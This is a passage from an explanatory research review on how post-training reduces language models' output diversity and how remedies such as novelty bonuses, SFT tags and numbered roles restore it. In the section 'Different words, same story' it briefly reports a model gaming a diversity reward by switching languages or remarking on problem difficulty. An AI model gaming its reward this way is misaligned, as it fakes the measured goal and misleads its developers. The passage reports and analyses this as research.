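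The method also worked in competition mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Compared with GRPO, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 points for a model with 4 billion weights and by 1.9 points for one with 14 billion. The success rate within 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Keeping variety therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, perhaps because a model that tries more approaches during training finds more that work.

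### A novelty bonus that wears off

Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents learned from rewards that faded with repetition. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They did not change the reward model's scores but added a bonus for novelty.

A small extra network takes the language model's internal representation of the text so far, along with the next token, and predicts the representation that will follow. The language model receives a larger bonus when this prediction is less accurate. As the network keeps learning, its predictions improve for text that comes up often, so the bonus for that text shrinks. The researchers gave no bonus when the language model picked its most likely token, to avoid rewarding routine choices.

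Like habituation, the fading bonus declines with repetition and stays high for unfamiliar text. It probably wouldn't recover after a pause, since the network would keep what it had learned. But the bonus encourages the language model to produce more varied text.

The bonus had a modest effect. Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 7 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. Their figures imply that the bonus recovered between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that ordinary RLHF had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the variety measured by embeddings. On general instructions, two of the models had more variety in wording than after SFT, but all four still had less variety as measured by embeddings.

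Quality hardly suffered. Across both tasks, reward-model scores differed from those of ordinary RLHF by between −0.03 and +0.16. The same reward model had guided the training, so these scores are a weak check on quality.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

These methods mostly address training on rewards or preferences, but SFT can remove a lot of variety before that training begins. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a way for a model to learn from example answers without learning their narrow range of subjects.

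Before SFT, a separate model labels each passage of the base model's training text with short tags for features such as topic, location or characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage. During SFT, tags for each example answer appear between the prompt and the answer. The model reads these tags but is not trained to predict them, so it learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning which tags are most common in the examples. In use, the model generates its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

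One story in the paper starts from tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, whereas an ordinary SFT model begins with a young girl named Alice. To measure variety, the researchers had a judge model label stories on eight features, such as genre and location, and calculated the average entropy of the labels:

| Model size (billion weights) | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of loss avoided |
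|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The largest model's average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) and without (62.4%). The main drawback is that developers have to train the base model with tags from the start. When the researchers introduced the tags only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06.

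The model also has to write the tags when it is in use. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without them, its score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT. As with verbalised sampling, the variety was still available but depended on how the model answered.

In a more direct test of the cause, the researchers fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the fewer topics the examples covered, the fewer the model wrote about. The number of topics had much less effect on models trained with tags. Since the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that a narrow range of examples can reduce a model's variety without any reward.

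### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a model that can switch between ordinary and varied answers. During training, the model answers each request in six numbered roles, assigned by prompts such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a diversity reward based on how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five.

To qualify, an answer must reach a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Penalties also apply to excessive length and switching language, which would otherwise be easy ways to look different.

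When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades after training, up from 18 before. On a set of open-ended tasks, the trained model had an embedding diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO. Its average accuracy on general tests was about 10 points higher than the original model's. If the user leaves out the role, the model is meant to answer as usual.

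The reward compares answers from different roles, so it doesn't require any single role to vary. Role 1 could always choose navy and role 2 always teal, which would make the model more responsive to the prompt but no more varied at a fixed prompt. Recognition training had a similar effect on Dierking and colleagues' models, which followed instructions again while their default answers stayed narrow. This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants forty shades of blue, but it does matter when judging whether the original narrowing has gone.

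### Different words, same story

A model can also score well on variety by changing only the features that researchers measure. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual word sequences in mathematics, it started writing in other languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, finds that stories became more alike in two less obvious features, their emotional arc and type of opening, even when training used methods meant to preserve diversity. For example, two stories might have different characters and settings but both open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. The paper tentatively attributes this to training exploiting and amplifying preferences hidden in the reward. If so, a diversity bonus would protect only the features it measures.

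Some of the other gains may be superficial in the same way. DivPO's results for full stories are based on word counts and similar statistics. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses embedding distance both as a reward and as a main measure of success. Li and colleagues used a classifier trained on the same human judgements as the one in *NoveltyBench*, so the training and the test share a definition of difference.

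The gains in mathematics are harder to dismiss, because a program confirmed that the models solved more problems. The labels in the tagging experiment covered narrative structure as well as names and places, so that result probably also reflects more than differences in wording. Neither experiment measured emotional arcs, though.

### From remedy to cause

A method can restore variety without addressing what reduced it. A bonus for rare answers pushes a model towards variety whatever made it narrow. Stance-distribution matching can move a model towards whatever mix of views a developer chooses, so its success reveals little about how the original mix arose.

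DivPO's designers attributed the loss of variety to reward optimisation, but the trained model gave about five times as many different names, cities and occupations as the model it started from. The method therefore did more than prevent a loss during its own training. It may have restored variety that earlier stages had removed, or created variety that the base model never had.

Comparisons that change a suspected cause tell us more about it than remedies that override it. The experiment with 5, 14 or 48 topics supports narrow fine-tuning data as a cause. The experiment with invented people supports reward training as another, since DPO on fresh answers reduced variety even though every valid answer earned the same reward. None of the remedies here tests typicality bias well. To do that, researchers would need to remove the raters' preference for familiar text and leave the rest of the training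 unchanged.

The remedies provide little evidence that habituation causes the loss of variety. None of them works by pausing the model's reward, and the one that most resembles habituation, the fading novelty bonus, made models' outputs more varied.
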